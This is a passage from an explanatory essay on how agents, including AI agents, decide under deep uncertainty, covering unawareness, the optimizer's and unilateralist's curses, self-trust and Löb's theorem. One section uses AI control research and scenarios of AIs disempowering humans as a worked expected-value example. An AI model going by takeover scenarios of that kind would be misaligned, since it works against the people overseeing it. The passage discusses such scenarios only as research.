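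Minimax regret also favours spreading risk. Manski finds that a planner who can split patients between two treatments should, under this rule, give some patients each treatment when it is unclear which is better. If the server holds 100 folders with the same unknown *p* of at most 0.25 per cent, an agent following minimax regret would delete about 69 and archive 31, whereas one following maximin would archive them all. The largest regret from the mixture is about 0.3 per folder, which is lower than for deleting or archiving all of them.

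Both rules depend on the ends of the range, which vague evidence often doesn't establish. In this example, maximin switches from deletion to archiving when the upper limit on *p* passes 0.20 per cent, and minimax regret does so at 0.31 per cent. An agent that can't say whether *p* is 0.1 or 5 per cent may have little basis for ruling out 6 per cent, which would matter in a case where the upper limit was near the switching point.

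Maximin's recommendation also depends on what counts as a state. If the states are "someone needs the files" and "nobody does", the worst results are −990 for deletion, −12 for archiving and 0 for leaving the files alone. Maximin then recommends leaving them alone, even if the chance that someone needs them is one in a billion. Stefánsson's example of crossing a street for £10 showed the same mistake. Maximin avoids it when applied to expected values over a range of probabilities.

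### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Every rule so far assumes that the agent has a complete list of what could happen. Manski acknowledges that decision theory supposes the decision maker doesn't contemplate possibilities missing from the list. The agent's list might leave out the payroll program that needs one of the old files.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that this has drastic consequences for impartial altruists, people who want to do what is best for everyone, everywhere and for all time. One can set out the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

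1. Someone has an impartial reason to prefer one strategy to another only if it has the higher expected value once the calculation includes possibilities that nobody has thought of.
2. This expected value is a set of numbers, and one strategy is better than another only if it comes out ahead on every reasonable way of assigning the probabilities.
3. When the aim is the good of everyone for all time, the sets are so wide that neither strategy comes out ahead every time.
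4. So impartial altruists should suspend judgement about which strategy is better.

The calculation starts with the hypotheses the agent has thought of, plus a "catch-all" for everything else. The agent then divides each hypothesis into more specific scenarios and gives each scenario a value. "AI takes over", for example, could mean that AIs turn everything within reach into paperclips, or that they leave humans 1 per cent of it. Since the agent can't say how likely each scenario is, it uses several probability distributions, such as one that splits these two scenarios 80 to 20 and one that splits them 20 to 80. It calculates an expected value for each distribution.

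The comparison in the second premise uses the same test as the liberal rule. DiGiovanni rejects averaging the results because the agent would have to choose weights, and any choice would be arbitrary.

Two considerations support the third premise. The catch-all is hard to constrain, and the hypotheses people think of may be a biased sample of those that exist. People who like to act may notice more reasons why a project would help, and those who fear risk may notice more ways it could do harm. Suppose you campaign for the welfare of digital minds and then realise that public sympathy might help hostile AIs gain power. Perhaps you should become more pessimistic about the effects you still haven't thought of, but it is unclear by how much.

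The hypotheses people do think of are also very coarse. Dividing them further helps only up to a point, because the number of categories grows exponentially. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future produce 1,024 categories, and someone would have to judge the probability and value of each.

DiGiovanni's worked example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing damage even if their goals conflict with ours. It sorts the future by whose values become permanent before a civilisation from Earth spreads into space. This table shows two of his estimates, which differ only in how good a future run by benevolent humans would be:

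| Whose values last | Change in probability | Value, estimate 1 | Contribution | Value, estimate 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs that have disempowered humans | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Relatively benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Relatively malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
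| **Total** | 0 | | **+0.0058** | | **−0.0122** |

The research makes an AI takeover less likely in both columns, but it does good overall in only one. The total can also turn negative if the research backfires, for instance by making AI companies complacent. In another pair of estimates, DiGiovanni changes the effect on the probability of takeover from −0.005 to +0.005, with a matching change in the catch-all, and the total falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045.

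DiGiovanni says that he made these numbers up, and that his point is the lack of any basis for more exact ones. The example shows how the sign could change, but it doesn't show that a well-informed person must accept ranges this wide. He quotes Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, who think no reasonable set of credences includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. He replies that this view understates the ways such work could do harm.

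### Replies to the argument

One reply is that agents can still make a precise best guess. Anyone can ask themselves what odds they would accept on a claim, and a careful guess may do better than chance. Those who think rational credences must be precise add that agents without precise credences can make a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off. In the disk example, an agent that can't rank deletion and archiving might switch its plan from archiving to deletion, and then to a slower method of archiving that is worth 0.5 less. It can't rank the options in either switch, but it ends up with a worse version of its original plan.

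This shows that such an agent needs to remember what it has already given up, not that it needs precise credences. If it remembers that ordinary archiving was available, it can refuse the second switch without going against any of its preferences. The case for relying on careful guesses is stronger when someone can check them. A company can compare an agent's guesses about old folders with later requests for files, but nobody can check guesses about the next million years this way.

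One can also accept imprecise credences and reject the second premise. Minimax regret can rank two strategies even when neither is better on every distribution. If the table's two estimates were the only reasonable ones, the largest regret would be 0.0058 for doing nothing and 0.0122 for the research strategy, so the rule would favour doing nothing. DiGiovanni would object that this treats made-up endpoints as more precise than they are. That objection is strong when the endpoints are guesses about the whole future, but much weaker when they come from a log of past clean-ups.

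Others object that suspending judgement gives no guidance, since an agent has to do something. DiGiovanni's conclusion concerns only reasons that come from the impartial good, so someone can still keep a promise or look after their family for other reasons. But he accepts that the lack of impartial guidance is far-reaching. It may even remove the impartial reason for further research, if the research would only find a strategy that is better than doing nothing but not better than what the person would otherwise have done.

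The disk example shows how this can happen. Archiving is better than leaving the files at every value of *p*. Deletion is better than leaving them at some values and worse at others, and the same is true when it is compared with archiving. On DiGiovanni's test, the agent therefore has no reason to archive rather than delete, even though only archiving is certain to have a positive expected value. Many people will see this as a reason to doubt the test, because someone responsible for the server would want an agent that archived the files.

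The argument is also much weaker against local aims. DiGiovanni accepts that people pursuing such aims can usually estimate probabilities well enough that the remaining error doesn't change their choice. For example, a company that wants more disk space without losing files its staff need will find out within a year or so whether anything went wrong. An agent working for that company can compare its options even if nobody can compare their effects on the next thousand years. The difference is one of degree, though, because pursuing many aims, such as the bed-net charity's, has some effects that people can check and others that they can't.

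### How an agent drops a causal model

An agent may discover what it left out when it sees the result of its action. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) represents this with causal models, which are sets of variables and equations describing how the variables affect each other. The agent divides its credence among several causal models, acts, and observes some of the results. It then usually raises its credence in the models that made those results more likely.

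This doesn't work when none of the models the agent considers could have produced the result. Every model gets a score of zero, so the agent can't divide its credence among them. Halpern and colleagues therefore also give the agent fallback beliefs for each possible body of evidence, including evidence it thought impossible. These beliefs represent how the agent would react to the surprise, though it doesn't hold them consciously or expect to need them.

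Their main example is an often-told story about British India, in which a governor pays a bounty for dead cobras. The snake population can be 0, 1 or 2, and the governor's payoff is −2 times the population, minus another 1 if he pays the bounty and people hunt. He believes hunting will reduce the population from 1 to 0, so he expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, and he introduces the bounty.

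The governor hasn't considered that people might breed cobras to collect the bounty. They do, and some of the snakes escape. The population rises to 2 and his payoff is −5. In his model, a bounty can't lead to more snakes, so he replaces it with one that includes breeding, then cancels the bounty.

The happy ending depends on Halpern and colleagues' assumption that the governor's fallback belief is the true model. A real governor who saw more snakes might have decided that the bounty was too small. Their model describes when an agent should give up its beliefs, but not how it comes up with better ones.

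An agent can also keep a false belief forever because its own actions prevent the surprise that would correct it. For example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun won't rise without it. The sun rises each day, as they predicted. Skipping the ritual once would show them the truth, but they never do because they expect a disaster. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the best action given the agent's beliefs produces nothing that would change those beliefs.

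They prove that if chance plays no role and the agent's beliefs allow it to reach the true model, its behaviour eventually settles into a steady state, though not necessarily one with true beliefs. When chance plays a role, the agent's behaviour may never settle. Suppose an agent believes that one of two actions succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but doesn't know which is which. In fact both succeed 50 per cent of the time. As the agent keeps choosing one action, it becomes convinced that this is the worse one and switches. The same then happens with the other action, so the agent keeps switching forever.

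### Putting a value on surprise

The governor never considers that his list of causal models might be incomplete. Halpern and colleagues also describe an "introspectively unaware" agent, which knows that it may have missed something but doesn't know what. For each action *a*, this agent estimates the probability ξ(*a*) that the result will be one it can't explain. It also has a number *v*\*, its best guess at the value of a discovery that forces it to abandon its current beliefs. The value of an action is then

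ξ(*a*) × *v*\* + (1 − ξ(*a*)) × *E*(*a*),

where *E*(*a*) is the expected value according to the agent's current beliefs. In the full model, *E*(*a*) also includes what the action would teach the agent for later decisions.

Suppose an action has an expected value of 10 if nothing surprising happens, and a 5 per cent chance of a surprise with value *v*\*. If *v*\* is −50, the action is worth 0.05 × (−50) + 0.95 × 10 = 7. If *v*\* is +50, it is worth 12. The possibility of surprise makes no difference when *v*\* is 10, and it lowers the action's value whenever *v*\* is below 10, even if *v*\* is positive. The better an agent's ordinary prospects, the less attractive surprises are. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is why the unknown mainly appeals to an agent with poor alternatives.

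The formula can change the choice on the shared server. At *p* = 0.1 per cent, deletion is worth 9 and archiving 7.98. Suppose deletion has a 2 per cent chance of causing an effect the agent hasn't thought of, archiving has none, and *v*\* is −50. Deletion is then worth 0.02 × (−50) + 0.98 × 9 = 7.82, which is less than 7.98, so archiving is better even on the estimate of *p* that most favours deletion. The agent can reach this conclusion without having thought of the payroll program.

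The formula does need two numbers, the chance of a surprise and its value, *v*\*. The chance can be estimated from experience. If 2 in every 100 clean-ups of unfamiliar folders have unexpectedly broken something, the agent has evidence for 2 per cent, and the model allows it to update this estimate as it goes. *v*\* is harder to justify, because the agent has to assign a value to something it can't describe, and DiGiovanni's objection to arbitrary precision applies. The formula doesn't even specify whether *v*\* is positive or negative. It also uses the same *v*\* for every action, although an unexpected result of deleting files is likely to be worse than an unexpected result of copying them.

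### When a learning agent reaches an unknown state

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, study an artificial agent that doesn't account for surprises until it meets one. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It estimates how much reward it can expect from each state of its environment and uses these estimates to choose its actions. When it reaches a state it didn't know existed, it has no estimate to use.

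Their solution is for the agent to give the new state the average value of the states it already knows, and then correct this estimate through experience. The learning method they build on needs estimates at least as high as the true values, so that the agent doesn't give up on good options too early. They therefore assume a "homeland condition", under which, with high probability, no unknown state is better than the average known one. The average is then a safe upper limit. They also show that starting from any fixed fraction of the average could break this guarantee.

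The main theorem limits the agent's total regret, which here means the reward it loses over the whole of its training compared with an agent that knew the best policy from the start. Let *H* be the number of steps in each training episode, *S* the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *T* the number of episodes. With high probability, the total regret is at most of the order of

√(*H*³*SAT*) + *H*⁴*SA* + *H*²*S*√*T*,

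ignoring logarithmic factors. The last term is the extra cost of starting without a full list of states. Because the limit grows roughly with the square root of *T*, four times as many episodes only double the total, and the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. In the long run, such an agent does about as well as one that knew all the states from the beginning.

This strong result depends on restrictive assumptions. The number of states and actions must be finite, and the agent must know all its possible actions in advance. Every action in every state must also have at least a minimum chance of leading to every other state in a single step. With 10,000 episodes of 10 steps each and a guarantee that holds with 90 per cent probability, the formula sets this minimum at 0.34 per cent, which allows no more than 294 states.

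This last assumption ensures that the agent discovers the unknown states quickly, with high probability within the first √*T* episodes, or 100 in this case. It also means that no mistake is permanent, because the agent can get from any state to any other and returns to its starting point after each episode. That doesn't hold for an agent that deletes a payroll file, because the file is still missing when the agent starts its next task.

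## How far can an agent trust its own judgement that an action is sound?

Even an agent that knew about the payroll program could reason badly about what it knows. It can allow for such errors without knowing what they are. Suppose the agent on the shared server calculates that *p*, the probability that someone needs the files, is 0.1 per cent, which favours deletion. It also knows that some of its calculations are wrong and that, when they are, *p* is usually about 5 per cent. If the chance of an error is *e*, the overall probability that someone needs the files is 0.1(1 − *e*) + 5*e* per cent. Archiving becomes better when this exceeds 0.2 per cent, which happens when *e* is a little over 2 per cent. So an agent that gets one such calculation in 40 wrong should archive the files, even though its calculation favours deleting them.

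### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when an agent compares several options and picks the one with the highest estimated value, that option will tend to be worth less than the agent expects, even if the agent has no general tendency to overestimate. An option can get a high estimate because it is good or because its value happened to be overestimated, and picking the highest estimate selects for both.

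Suppose an agent considers ten plans, each with a true value of 0. Its estimates are right on average, but each has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.54, so an agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate will expect to gain about 1.54 on average but will gain nothing. If carrying out a plan requires resources worth 1, at least one plan will seem worthwhile 82 per cent of the time.

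Considering more options makes this worse. When all the plans are worthless, the highest estimate averages 0.85 with three plans and about 2 with thirty, according to the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The curse is weaker when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three options whose true values lie at equal intervals. In this table, the unit is the standard deviation of the errors, and the disappointment is the estimate of the chosen option minus its true value:

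| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | All three are equal |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The original paper gave the disappointment for a gap of 1 as 0.22, less than half the correct figure, because of an error in its simulation model.

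### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is the agent's view of how good such options tend to be before it looks at the details. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the corrected estimate is

(prior variance × estimate + error variance × prior mean) ÷ (prior variance + error variance),

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. The formula shrinks every estimate towards the prior mean, and the least reliable ones the most.

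Shrinking estimates toward the average can reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose plans of a certain kind have values with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An elaborate plan looks worth 6, but it depends on many uncertain steps, and this estimate has an error variance of 9. A plain plan looks worth 3, with an error variance of 1. The corrected estimate is 6/10 = 0.6 for the elaborate plan and 3/2 = 1.5 for the plain one. If both estimates had been equally reliable, shrinking would have lowered the agent's expectations without changing its choice.

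*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a more extreme case. The true values again have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but a faulty instrument is equally likely to add or subtract 10. An option that measures 9 is almost certainly worth −1, because a true value of 19 is extremely unlikely. An option that measures −9 is almost certainly worth 1, so the agent should pick it despite its much lower measurement.

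All of this depends on having a suitable prior. In the example of the ten worthless plans, a prior variance of 1 would only halve the best estimate, from 1.54 to 0.77, when the right answer is 0. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis reduces this problem by using all the estimates together to infer how much the options really differ. If the ten estimates vary about as much as errors alone would make them, the agent can infer that the plans are nearly equal and shrink the estimates almost all the way to their average. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), an earlier paper by the same author used this kind of analysis a year after Smith and Winkler's paper, and other papers cited that earlier paper only three times in twenty years.

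Such corrections work best where an agent makes many similar choices. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies shrinkage to A/B tests, the randomised trials companies use to compare versions of a product. A company that has run hundreds of these tests knows roughly how large a real improvement tends to be, but an agent considering an unprecedented action has no record of similar actions to draw on.

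In his lecture *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim also asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. He suggests looking for an option that would be good enough even if the estimates were badly wrong. Suppose the agent needs a value of at least 1. The elaborate plan would still deliver this if its estimate were 5 too high, which is 1.7 times its standard error of 3. The plain plan's estimate can be only 2 too high, but that is twice its standard error of 1, so the plain plan is safer. If the agent needs a value of 2, the elaborate plan is safer, because its estimate can be 1.3 standard errors too high and the plain plan's can be only 1. This method doesn't need a prior, but it does need a target and some idea of how large the errors might be.

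Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent searching a very large number of plans looks for the one that scores best by its own standards, including its prior. The search may therefore find a plan that exploits flaws in the prior, and the agent can't use the prior to correct for those flaws.

### The unilateralist's curse

The same selection effect can arise when several agents consider the same action. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) discuss cases where any member of a group can act without the others' agreement. All the members want what is best for everyone, but they judge independently and make mistakes. Whether the action happens then depends on the most optimistic member's judgement.

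If each agent has a probability *p* of misjudging a harmful act as good, the probability that at least one of *N* agents will do it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five agents who each make this mistake 10 per cent of the time, that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With twenty, it is 88 per cent. The formula assumes that their errors are independent. If all five rely on the same flawed report, they will tend to err together, and the probability falls towards 10 per cent.

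In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia, where there were almost none in the wild. He released them, thinking that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many people could have done the same, and one person's misjudgement was enough to cause the damage, however cautious everyone else was.

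The curse also works in reverse. When every member of a group has a veto, the most pessimistic member decides. In Norse mythology, for example, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr stays in the underworld.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents in these situations should act alone less often. They describe three ways to follow it:

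- **Share information.** The agents pool their evidence and arguments before anyone acts. This can be slow, people may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the information is itself what some of them want to keep secret.
- **Correct the estimate.** Each agent asks what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it to be bad, since only then does its own decision make a difference. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, an agent on its own should act whenever its estimate is above 0. With two agents, the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1.
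- **Defer in action.** Agents keep their own opinions but let a law, a vote or a chosen member decide. In one deliberately silly version, the tallest person decides.

A rule for making the decision can stop good acts as well as harmful ones. Suppose each of five agents also misjudges a good act as harmful 10 per cent of the time:

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful act happens | Chance that a good act happens |
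|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| One chosen agent | 10% | 90% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

A majority vote does very well here because independent errors rarely affect three of the five agents at once. It does badly when most of the group share a prejudice. If each agent has a 60 per cent chance of rejecting a good act, a majority will approve it only 32 per cent of the time. If the agents were free to act alone, at least one would do it 92 per cent of the time.

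The main objection to deferring is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues admit the general point, and the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their admission against the principle of deferring.

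Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures, and that a vote that included the public might have supported Ellsberg. Their most important reply is that societies have often discouraged independent action too much for other reasons, so the curse may have done some good by offsetting this. The case for conformity therefore depends on the group. An agent should defer more readily when the others have judged independently and have nothing to lose from the action than when they share an interest in preventing it.

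### Evidence that one's reasoning is faulty

Someone who disagrees with an agent may have found a flaw in its reasoning or may only suspect one. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) imagines an AI agent that examines a software library and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually flawed, but can't find a particular mistake.

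The library's source code is first-order evidence, because it bears directly on whether the function is vulnerable. The warning is higher-order evidence, because it bears on whether the agent has reasoned well. If the agent accepts the warning but still believes its conclusion, it is "epistemically akratic", meaning it believes something while believing that it isn't justified in doing so.

Philosophers disagree about what an agent should do in this position. Some hold that the warning removes the agent's justification, so the agent should give up its conclusion. Others hold that correct reasoning still justifies the conclusion, so the agent should reject the misleading warning. A third group thinks the agent can reasonably believe both the conclusion and the warning, since the code supports the first and the evaluator's record supports the second.

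Whichever view is right, there is a practical argument for giving up the conclusion. If warnings are usually accurate and the agent can't tell which ones are misleading, it will do better by always obeying them than by always ignoring them. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that people can't normally tell, because they would have to be sensitive to mistakes they had failed to notice.

Agolli thinks that an artificial agent might do this. The agent's self-assessment judges whether a conclusion is justified, and another process decides whether the agent keeps it. That second process could respond to an internal signal that the self-assessment can't use. There is some evidence for such a gap in language models. Orgad and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect a model's wrong answers from its internal states. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85, where 0.5 is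 chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 when they asked the model whether its answer was true.

Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that have all received a warning. The reasoning is faulty in 900 cases and sound in 100. Keeping a sound conclusion scores 1, keeping a faulty one scores −1, and giving up a conclusion scores 0. An agent that gives up everything scores 0, and one that keeps everything scores 100 − 900 = −800. If the internal signal is present in 95 per cent of the sound cases and 5 per cent of the faulty ones, an agent that keeps only the conclusions with the signal keeps 95 sound and 45 faulty ones, and scores 50.

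The agent's self-assessment doesn't have access to this signal but has some information of its own, such as the result of an imperfect check. It approves 60 of the 1,000 conclusions and rejects the rest:

| | Sound | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Signal present, self-assessment approves | 38 | 1 |
| Signal present, self-assessment rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Signal absent | 5 | 855 |

Letting the self-assessment veto the agent's conclusions lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37. The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but a veto would change the outcome only in the 101 cases in the middle row, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. A judge can be very reliable overall and still do worse than chance in the cases where it would overrule the agent.

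Whether a veto helps depends on how informative the signal is and how costly mistakes are. Let π be the proportion of warned conclusions that are sound, *v* the value of keeping a sound one and *w* the cost of keeping a faulty one. Using the signal does better than giving up every warned conclusion only if the signal is more than

(1 − π)*w* ÷ (π*v*)

times as likely in sound cases as in faulty ones. In the example, this threshold is 9, and the signal is 95/5 = 19 times as likely. If the signal were present in 60 per cent of sound cases and 10 per cent of faulty ones, the ratio would be only 6. The agent would then keep 60 sound conclusions and 90 faulty ones, and its score of −30 would be worse than giving up everything.

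The veto is also better when mistakes are harmful enough. In the 101 disputed cases, keeping the conclusions is worthwhile only if 57*v* is greater than 44*w*, so the loss from a faulty conclusion must be less than about 1.3 times the gain from a sound one. An agent that gains 10 by deleting a folder and loses 990 if it is wrong is clearly better off with the veto.

The agent often has options besides obeying or ignoring the warning. Suppose it can check a conclusion before reporting it, that each check lowers its score by 0.2, and that the check always reveals whether the reasoning was sound. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would score 57 − 44 = 13. Checking them and reporting only the sound ones would score 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. The 39 conclusions that pass the self-assessment are so rarely faulty that checking them would lower the score. Agolli concludes that a negative self-assessment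 should prompt closer scrutiny, and may be a good reason to delay an irreversible action, even when it isn't a good enough reason to give up the belief.

Agolli thinks it would be a mistake to train an agent so that its conclusions and self-assessments always agree. Suppose an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier, but identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. In its self-assessment, the agent rightly rejects this conclusion. From the outside, this conflict looks the same as the one in the software example, but here the agent should change its conclusion. Training for agreement could also teach the agent to approve whatever it believes.

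Agolli chose the numbers to show what is possible, and nobody has shown that any current AI system fits the description. The experiments on language models measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound. An agent also can't assume that its reluctance to change its mind is informative. It needs a record of past disputes, checked against the facts, to know whether it was perceptive or stubborn.

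### Why a reasoner can't prove that it is sound

Mathematicians have shown that one kind of agent cannot prove that its own reasoning is reliable. This agent is a program that accepts a statement only if it can derive it, by fixed rules, from fixed axioms that include ordinary arithmetic. The program is sound if everything it can prove is true. To prove its own soundness, it would have to prove, for every statement A, that if it can prove A, then A is true. By Löb's theorem (1955), it can prove this for a given A only if it can prove A itself.

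The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then A is true." Suppose the program could prove that A is true if A is provable. Then it could reason as follows:

1. If I can prove L, I can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. Putting these together gives a proof of A. So if L is provable, A is provable.
2. If A is provable, A is true. So if L is provable, A is true.
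3. That is exactly what L says, so I have now proved L.
4. L is therefore provable, and by step 2, A is true.

The same argument works for any statement, including 0 = 1. A program that could certify all its own proofs could therefore prove anything, so its proofs would be worthless.

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may act only after it has proved a certain statement. The machine builds an assistant that reasons exactly as it does, and the assistant reports that it has found a proof. The machine can't act on the report because, although it knows that the statement is provable, it can't conclude that the statement is true without going through the proof line by line. It has the same problem with its own reasoning if it finds a short argument that a proof exists but the proof itself is too long to write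 out.

Letting the machine act when it knows that a proof exists fixes these two cases. But suppose it proves only that "either A is true or A is provable". Either possibility should be enough, yet the machine still can't act, because it has proved neither separately. Weaver's solution adds the notion of an "assertible" statement, meaning one that has a perfect justification. His system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and it avoids contradiction because it has no general rule that assertible statements are true. This gives the machine a weaker kind of trust in itself.

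Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent making long-term plans has to trust its future self in a similar way. If that trust rests on trusting all its own proofs, the agent runs into Löb's theorem. If it trusts its future self for no reason, it may put off a task forever, because it is always confident it will do it later.

Löb's theorem is compatible with an agent reasoning soundly and verifying particular plans. A stronger set of axioms can also prove that a weaker one is sound, although the stronger set then can't prove its own soundness. The theorem doesn't directly apply to agents that estimate probabilities instead of proving theorems. The agent on the shared server can estimate its error rate from a log of past decisions, as an engineer tests a bridge without first proving that engineering is sound. But the agent can't have a guarantee that covers all its reasoning and depends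 only on that reasoning.

### People in charge of simulated towns

Track records therefore matter, and people's records in complicated systems are often poor. From the 1970s onwards, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner put people in charge of simulated places to see how they dealt with side effects. In the best-known study, 48 participants each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a small town in a computer model that linked more than 2,000 variables. They could change taxes, housing and much else. Although all the mayors had the same powers, many left the town worse off than others did.

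In another simulation, twelve participants tried to improve life in an African region called Tanaland. Often, better food and medical care made the population grow until it outgrew the food supply and a famine followed. Each measure did what the participant wanted, but together they caused the famine.

*The Logic of Failure* (Dörner, 1990) describes a similar simulation about the Moro, a fictional semi-nomadic tribe in the Sahel. Participants gather information, make decisions, see some of the effects and decide again. They can't directly observe some important variables, such as the groundwater level, so a participant who drills wells can see the herds growing without noticing that the water is running out. Some participants still did well.

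Scores on intelligence tests only weakly predicted who would succeed in Lohhausen. Dörner's team also experimented with giving participants different training, but the psychologist Funke points out that the effects of training were much less striking than the weak link with test scores. Intelligence may still be useful in running a real town. Participants were new to the job and had to work out what the model contained, whereas a real mayor has advisers and predecessors.

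People also do badly in much simpler systems. Reichert and Dörner (1988) found that participants often failed to control the temperature of a simulated refrigerated warehouse by hand. In the "beer game", where players order stock along a supply chain, John Sterman (1989) found that teams' costs were on average ten times higher than a benchmark. When Mark Paich and Sterman (1993) had people manage the launch of a new product, a naive fixed policy outperformed them in 87 per cent of cases. This last result is the most troubling for anyone who relies on case-by-case judgement, because the policy ignored the details that participants tried to take into account.

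Knowing how a system works isn't always enough to control it. In studies by Süß and by Putz-Osterloh in the 1990s, participants could accurately repeat what researchers had told them about the connections between a system's parts, but they didn't control the system significantly better.

Asking people to examine their own understanding has had better results. Güss and colleagues (2009) interrupted participants in a firefighting simulation to ask which aspects of the game they understood well, which they didn't, and what they would do differently. According to *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection*, these participants then did better than those who had no such help and those who spent the break on an unrelated task. In a 2010 study by Güss and colleagues, people who thought aloud during two simulations rarely reflected in this way, and they were not prompted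 to.

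## What does it mean to judge an action as a whole?

The participants who caused famines in Dörner's simulations judged each measure by the one result they wanted from it. An obvious remedy is to judge an action as a whole, but this can mean three different things:

- **Counting all the effects.** The agent adds side effects and second-order effects to the intended ones and judges the total.
- **Judging the policy.** The agent asks what would happen if it always acted in this way, or what sort of character the action expresses.
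- **Attending to everything.** The agent keeps every consideration it notices in view, including those it can't measure, and makes an overall judgement without adding them up.

People who recommend a "holistic" view often mix these up, although they can lead to different choices.

### Counting all the effects

An agent that leaves out a real side effect will misjudge the total value of its action. Counting more effects would always help if the agent knew how large they were, but it has to estimate them, and a bad enough estimate will make it misjudge the total by more than leaving the effect out would.

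Suppose an action has an intended benefit of 1, which the agent knows. The side effects of such actions average 0, with a standard deviation of 2. The agent can estimate the side effects of this particular action, but its errors have a standard deviation of 6. It acts if the total looks positive and otherwise does nothing. If the side effects and errors are independent and normally distributed, the results are as follows:

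| What the agent does with its estimate | Average value of its choices |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1.00 |
| Adds it at face value | 0.81 |
| Shrinks it to a tenth, then adds it | 1.02 |

An agent that ignores the estimate always acts, and gains 1 on average. An agent that takes the estimate at face value often gives up a good action because of an error. Shrinking the estimate to a tenth of its size, the same kind of correction that reduces the optimizer's curse, gains 0.02 more than ignoring it, which may not be worth the effort of making the estimate. If the errors had a standard deviation of only 1, taking the estimate at face value would raise the average gain to 1.32.

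These errors are as likely to favour the action as to count against it, unless the agent chooses which effects to count. Suppose an action has ten side effects of equal size, five good and five bad, and someone who wants to go ahead notices four of the good ones and two of the bad ones. The side effects seem to add up to +2, although the true total is 0. This kind of error grows as more effects are counted. If there were a hundred side effects and the person noticed the same proportions of good and bad ones, the total would seem to be +20.

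For example, a vegan who has eaten a bad meal at a vegan restaurant may worry that an honest review will send people to restaurants that serve meat. Lying and praising the meal then seems better for animals. But diners who trust the review may conclude that even the best vegan food is terrible, and good vegan restaurants will find it harder to stand out. People who discover the lie may also stop believing what vegans say about health. Whether the lie seems justified depends on which of these effects the reviewer considers, and it is tempting to stop looking for more once the answer is convenient. Deciding which kinds of effects to count before finding out which option they favour can partly prevent this.

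### Rules and case-by-case calculation

A standard of rightness is whatever makes an action right, and a decision procedure is a method of choosing actions. Consequentialists can believe that the right action is the one with the best consequences and still advise people not to work out the consequences every time they act. Similarly, a good investment is one that makes money, but "buy whatever will go up" is useless advice. A saver may do better by putting the same sum into a broad fund every month.

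In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) apply a similar distinction to cluelessness, between substantive rationality, which concerns what an agent chooses, and procedural rationality, which concerns how it chooses. An agent that tried to account for every distant effect might never decide, or might spend far too much effort on small choices. Thorstad and Mogensen argue that it is often rational to use heuristics, simple methods that leave out some information, including ones that ignore long-term effects altogether.

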